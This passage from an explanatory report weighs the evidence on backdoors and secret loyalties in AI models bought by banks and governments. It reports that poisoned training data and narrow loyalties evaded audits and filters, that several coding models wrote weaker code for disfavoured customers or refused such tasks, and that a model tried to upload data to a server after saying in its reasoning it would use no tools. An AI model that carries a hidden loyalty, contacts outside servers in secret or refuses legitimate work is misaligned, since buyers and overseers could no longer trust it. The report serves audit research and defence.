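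Admissions were not reliable evidence either, because models questioned this way often produce made-up hidden objectives that fit the question. A second model flagged 106 completions as revealing the loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger read them all and found that only 71 did.

The automated auditor Petri did little better. In 20 conversations per model at each level, its scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from untouched ones until it was given both the principal and the activating condition. With that information, people reading the loyal models' transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them. But they also saw apparently loyal behaviour in 70% of transcripts from the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model, because it tended to go along with extreme requests. An auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong model.

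The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, which made it harder to catch but would also make it less useful to an attacker. The models were small by late-2026 standards and came from one family, and ten prompts per technique is a modest effort. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. These results are evidence against that guess for narrow loyalties, but the experiment didn't test the broad kind that Forethought mainly had in mind.

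### Monitoring the training data

The same loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Expected number in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
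|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor missed more than half of the poisoned conversations expected in these samples, but a reviewer needed to read only a few flagged conversations to find one that was actually poisoned. One is enough to reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned conversations encouraged political violence and Lamerton and Roger see no innocent reason for this kind of training data to contain such an example.

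Poisoned examples would be harder to recognise in a payment model's training data. A suspicious payment labelled "release" looks like a clerk's mistake, and only the repeated phrase suggests otherwise. Sampling is also unreliable when few examples are poisoned. If one example in 1,000 were poisoned, a sample of 100 would include a poisoned one less than 10% of the time, so the monitor would have to read every example.

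Some poisoned training data may escape detection even if an auditor reads all of it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes Phantom Transfer, a 2026 experiment by Draganov and colleagues. They told one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its replies to general questions and removed every overt mention of the country. Other models trained on those replies still became favourable to the UK. A judge given an exact description of the attack could not filter out the poison, and rewriting every reply did not help. The attack changed the models' sentiment, which is far from making a model plan on a principal's behalf.

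This method could help either buyer only if the vendor in A and the developer in D let an inspector run it on their premises.

### Replies in defence of auditing

Auditors who have the model's weights can examine more evidence. The theorem's white-box result covers special networks, whereas the backdoors researchers build in language models usually leave traces. Lamerton and Roger expect that white-box methods may succeed where their own methods failed, and they invite others to try such methods on their models. The activation comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues gave uneven results, though. They scored how well the method ranked groups of prompts by relevance to the backdoor, where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.91 on one jailbreak backdoor, compared with 0.31 for a random order, and 0.40 on a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed string, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

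An auditor can also narrow the search by working through a list of likely principals, such as Banerjee's list of about 25. Lamerton and Roger found that an auditor who suspects the right principal can confirm the suspicion by swapping names. When the auditor had full knowledge of the loyalty, their techniques gave a positive result 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four other politicians.

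However, testing 25 principals against 40 possible activating conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations. A broadly loyal model also has no fixed trigger for inversion methods to recover. But it would have to keep judging whether to act, and that reasoning might be detectable in its internal activity even when it does nothing.

The attacker also faces difficulties, which people who favour auditing think the theorem understates. A launderer has to get the trigger into a live payment, and it has to survive any changes the sending bank and the vendor's software make to the text. It also has to work the first time, because a failed attempt sends a suspicious payment to a human reviewer. Evading detection can also make a backdoor less reliable, as it did in the evasion tests by Haselhorst and colleagues.

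The buyer can make it harder for an attacker to use a backdoor by limiting what the payer can write. If the bank replaces the free-text line with 200 standard purpose codes, the payer can no longer write a trigger there. Those codes, 180 currencies and 500 receiving banks make 18 million combinations for each suspicious payment. The customs authority could test them all in five hours on a server that handles 1,000 payments a second. A clean result would prove that no combination of those three fields triggers a backdoor for that payment. However, the parties' names would still be free text, because sanctions screening needs them, and the attacker could move the trigger there.

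### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Most published detection rates come from tests in which the attackers didn't know the audit or the auditors knew that something was wrong. Forethought proposes a contest that would correct the first problem, in which one team plants a backdoor or secret loyalty and another tries to catch it. The auditors start with the best current methods and freeze them. The attackers then get increasing access until they succeed. They can add large amounts of poisoned data, practise against the frozen audit, and finally examine the model's weights during training. Once they succeed, they freeze their attack and the auditors improve their methods.

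The contest would run with and without a tamper-proof record of all training data, to show whether auditors can win without one. Forethought also suggests letting the auditors move last and giving them more computing power than the attackers. A real buyer seldom gets to move last, because a vendor can study published audit methods before it delivers the model.

To answer the bank's question, the organisers would have to mix clean models in with the backdoored ones, keep the proportion secret and give some auditors only query access. By the 3/n rule, an audit would have to catch all of about 300 backdoored models to show a miss rate below 1%, and pass all of about 300 clean ones to show a false alarm rate below 1%. At least some of the models should be payment models, because several existing methods fail on models with only two possible answers.

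If audits consistently found backdoors planted by attackers who had practised against them, the bank could reasonably set d high, at least for attackers with similar skill and resources. If the audits kept missing them, a clean audit would deserve little weight in the decision to buy. Neither result would rule out a backdoor of the kind in the theorem, because an audit would, by definition, never detect one that had been planted successfully.

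## Where hidden behaviour has been found so far

Audits can miss a backdoor, so many buyers rely on two rougher guides, the supplier's country and how often anyone has found hidden behaviour in a real product. Most of the published evidence on the supplier's country comes from tests of Chinese models that write code. The payment-screening model doesn't write code, but the vendor in A may well use such a model to write the software around it.

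### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant words in a request affected the security of the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The researchers used the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not influence the result.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks. With each task they sent the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", to which they added a customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They paired every task with 121 versions of this instruction and sent each pairing five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying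 vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 43% rise as "almost 50%". Mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned there, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

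The Tibet result could be due to chance. Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the Tibet one between two groups of 250 about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising among 120 comparisons. Several topics sensitive in China all pushed the result in the same direction, which is better evidence than the largest single number.

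CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which then made its code less secure. If that is right, the model has something like a trigger but no backdoor, because nobody planned the effect, though a customer in Tibet would get weaker code whether or not anyone had planned it.

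### Booz Allen and Hirundo

Two later tests examined whether it mattered who the customer was. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder that the security company Hirundo published in October 2026. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the raw rates. All the figures below come from companies that sell security services.

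| Test | Model | Customers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | Industrial control system in Tibet, against none named | 27.2% of answers vulnerable, against 19% |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | US government agency, against none named | Vulnerability score up 130% |
| Booz Allen | MiniMax M2.5 | The same | Up 20% |
| Booz Allen | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The same | Up 5% |
| Booz Allen | Kimi K2.5 | The same | No change |
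| Booz Allen | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Down 18% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | US defence contractor, against a Chinese one | 70% of apps vulnerable, against 59% |

Booz Allen says it saw no model insert a backdoor and has no proof that the flaws were intentional. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology services, so it could gain from such a ban. The four Chinese developers did not respond to questions from Fox News.

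The experiment is too small to show much about countries. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 runs, of which the company scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because models refused so many tasks. That is an average of less than one scored run for each of the 1,080 combinations of five models, eight tasks and 27 customer descriptions, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. Three of the five models did worse for the US agency. The only American model was not among them, but if the three were picked at random, it would be left out 40% of the time. Kimi K2.5, which is Chinese, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five.

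The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. It states that every Chinese model always refused the tasks directed against China, but gives DeepSeek's average refusal rate on such tasks as 8%. *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is an entry about the study in an incident database run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Its AI-generated summary contradicts Booz Allen's result by listing Kimi K2.5 among the models that wrote significantly more vulnerable code for US government users.

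Hirundo edited Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The gap between American and Chinese customers then disappeared. This is good evidence that the cause is in the weights, though Hirundo sells this kind of editing and tested only one model. It doesn't show whether the gap was intentional, because an accidental association would also be in the weights.

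A buyer should also compare these gaps with how often models write insecure code when there is no political trigger. In October 2026 the security company Veracode (2026) tested 18 models on security tasks without such triggers. They passed 62% of the tasks on average, with the 12 American models averaging 64% and the six Chinese ones 59%. But the American scores ranged from 44% to 73%, and one of Alibaba's models, at 68%, beat seven of the 12 American ones. A buyer choosing among these models would therefore learn more from a model's own score than from its country.

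No one appears to have published a trigger test of this kind on a European model. Booz Allen and Hirundo included no European models, and CrowdStrike does not name the two Western models whose results it published.

### Political answers

A model's country of origin is a much better guide to what it says about politics. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested 46 models from 28 developers with 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 32 matched questions on other subjects. The models that selectively refused the sensitive questions were mostly Chinese. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), all seven Chinese models echoed the Chinese state's framing more often than either of the two non-Chinese models when questioned in Chinese. If origin made no difference, all seven would rank above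 the other two by chance one time in 36.

Models developed outside China also have political leanings. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models score policies and varied which power endorsed them. When GPT-5 had to give a short reason, its average score was 82.2 for policies the United States endorsed and 65.7 for those Russia endorsed. Claude Sonnet's averages were 72.0 and 49.4. DeepSeek's scores barely varied with the endorser until the researchers asked it for reasons. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model from France's Mistral changed its position under different prompts on 19 of 24 issues. DeepSeek always took pro-Chinese-government positions on the four issues where they were relevant.

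These studies show that a government's rules can shape the political bias a model displays openly. They are only weak evidence that the same government has hidden a trigger in a payment model.

### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares Chinese models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

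CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on advanced American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get past the models' refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

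None of these findings is about a hidden trigger. They still matter to a buyer, because a launderer who can talk a model into releasing a payment doesn't need a backdoor. But the comparison has gaps as a test of whether a model's country of origin matters. All the other models were American, and CAISI found DeepSeek's models less capable, so the effects of country and quality are hard to separate. CAISI published counts of Chinese narratives but not of American ones. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the evaluator was not neutral.

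In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they measured how well it could carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards stopped it. This again is different from looking for hidden behaviour. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting browser flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models were not named, which makes the comparison hard for outsiders to repeat.

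### Models with more than one origin

A rule based on origin also needs a way to decide where a model comes from. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, made by training Llama, an American model, on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than the original's. The AI company CTGT got a different result when it trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the new model described the evidence for Uyghur detention camps when asked about them. CTGT sells custom models, though not ones based on Chinese models.

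Even copies of a model sold under the same name can behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 departed from other models' answers on subjects sensitive in China, but that the copy hosted by Amazon did not. The vendor in A could therefore buy "DeepSeek-R1" and get a model that behaves differently depending on the host. The bank may not even know that the product contains it. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

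### Two disputed reports

The first disputed case is the claim that an outsider altered DeepSeek R1 through text left in public code repositories. If true, it would be the first known poisoning of a commercial model by an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne cite a single report for it. If the model repeats the outsider's text, that shows only that the text reached it, and a hosted chatbot with web search might have just read the page. Because the weights are public, a sceptic could run the model offline, check whether the phrase still works, and compare the model with one trained before the text appeared. Until someone documents such a check, the claim is plausible but not established. Even if confirmed, it would not be evidence of bad intent by DeepSeek, since the company would be the victim.

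The second case looks more like a vendor's backdoor. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model, to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing, although it wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. The test environment blocked the attempt. Cohere then gave the model the start of a network command to complete, and some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba.

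The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that outside researchers doubted this was sabotage. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if those routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics added that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour and had not measured how often it happened unprompted. Cohere is a potential competitor of Alibaba, though its co-founder Ivan Zhang also said it was hard to assign intention. The customs authority in C would not need to know whether the upload was sabotage, because its firewall would block it either way.

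### Ordinary attacks and confirmed backdoors

Attacks on the software and accounts around AI products are common and well documented. The LiteLLM compromise alone exposed credentials from about 2,500 organisations, by security companies' counts. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, using an open-source attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker did not need a backdoor in anything the banks had bought.

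*The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes*, from the single-author newsletter Tech Trenches, retells Binance's account of a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange on 29 October. One engineer had installed a tampered copy of a popular AI coding tool in June, and another ran malware during a fake job interview in September. The intruders later used an internal AI tool to take over more engineers' machines, where they found the access token they needed. Binance has not said whether the June infection contributed to the theft. The author thinks a model in such a case does as much damage as its access allows.

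Researchers have planted many backdoors by altering the weights of their own models, but none of the investigations described here has publicly confirmed that a vendor deliberately put a backdoor in an AI product that a bank or government bought. CrowdStrike thought sabotage unlikely, Booz Allen had no proof of it, and the Pentagon never showed that Claude contained a backdoor. In July 2026 Semafor wrote that no solid evidence had ever confirmed officials' fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models.

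### How much the lack of cases proves

A buyer hears of a backdoor only if somebody notices it, traces it to a deliberate act and publishes the finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of these steps are 20%, 25% and 20%. The chance c that a given backdoor becomes public is then 1%. If m products have backdoors, the probability that the public has heard of none is

(1 − c)ᵐ.

If each backdoor had a 1% chance of being found and made public, there would be a 37% chance that none of a hundred backdoors had become public. If that chance were 50% for each backdoor, just five would produce at least one public case 97% of the time. The lack of public cases so far is therefore strong evidence against there being many backdoors only if people are good at finding them, and the audit results suggest they are not.

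Malware is easier to notice than tampering with a model's weights because it contacts strange servers, crashes machines and leads to stolen files being offered for sale. The published cases therefore exaggerate how much more common malware is. Banerjee and Aarne give a better reason to think that tampering with weights is rare. They argue that most criminals can make more money with less effort from theft or ransomware.

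Uncertainty about how likely a backdoor is makes it hard to set a budget. If a bank expects an intrusion through the vendor's software in 5% of years, at a cost of $10 million, a control that halves this risk saves $250,000 a year on average. If the yearly chance of a damaging backdoor is 0.1% and the loss would be $50 million, an audit that catches half of all backdoors saves $25,000 a year. If the chance is 1%, the audit saves $250,000, as much as the first control. The bank cannot tell from the public record which chance is closer to the truth. Measures that work against both intrusions and backdoors, such as blocking outbound connections, are easier to justify.

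### Evidence that would settle the two questions

To find out whether origin matters, researchers could run the same trigger test on models from many countries. They would need models from several developers in each country, since a single American model cannot represent them all. The triggers should include subjects sensitive in Washington, Paris and Delhi as well as Beijing, along with neutral phrases of the same length. To reliably detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% across 120 comparisons, the researchers would need about 1,000 answers for each version of the request, four times as many as CrowdStrike collected. They should name every model they test and have the code graded by someone with no product to sell.

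Such a test would find only triggers that the researchers thought to include, and it could not show intent. Establishing intent would require the developer's training data or testimony from someone who worked on it.

To establish how common backdoors are, a regulator would have to require vendors, buyers and auditors to report every confirmed case of hidden behaviour and how they found it. They would also have to report audits that found nothing, because a list of incidents such as the OECD's does not show how many products have been checked. If 300 randomly chosen products passed flawless audits, the 3/n rule would put the share with backdoors below about 1%. If the audits caught only one backdoor in ten, the same results would be consistent with a share of up to about 10%.
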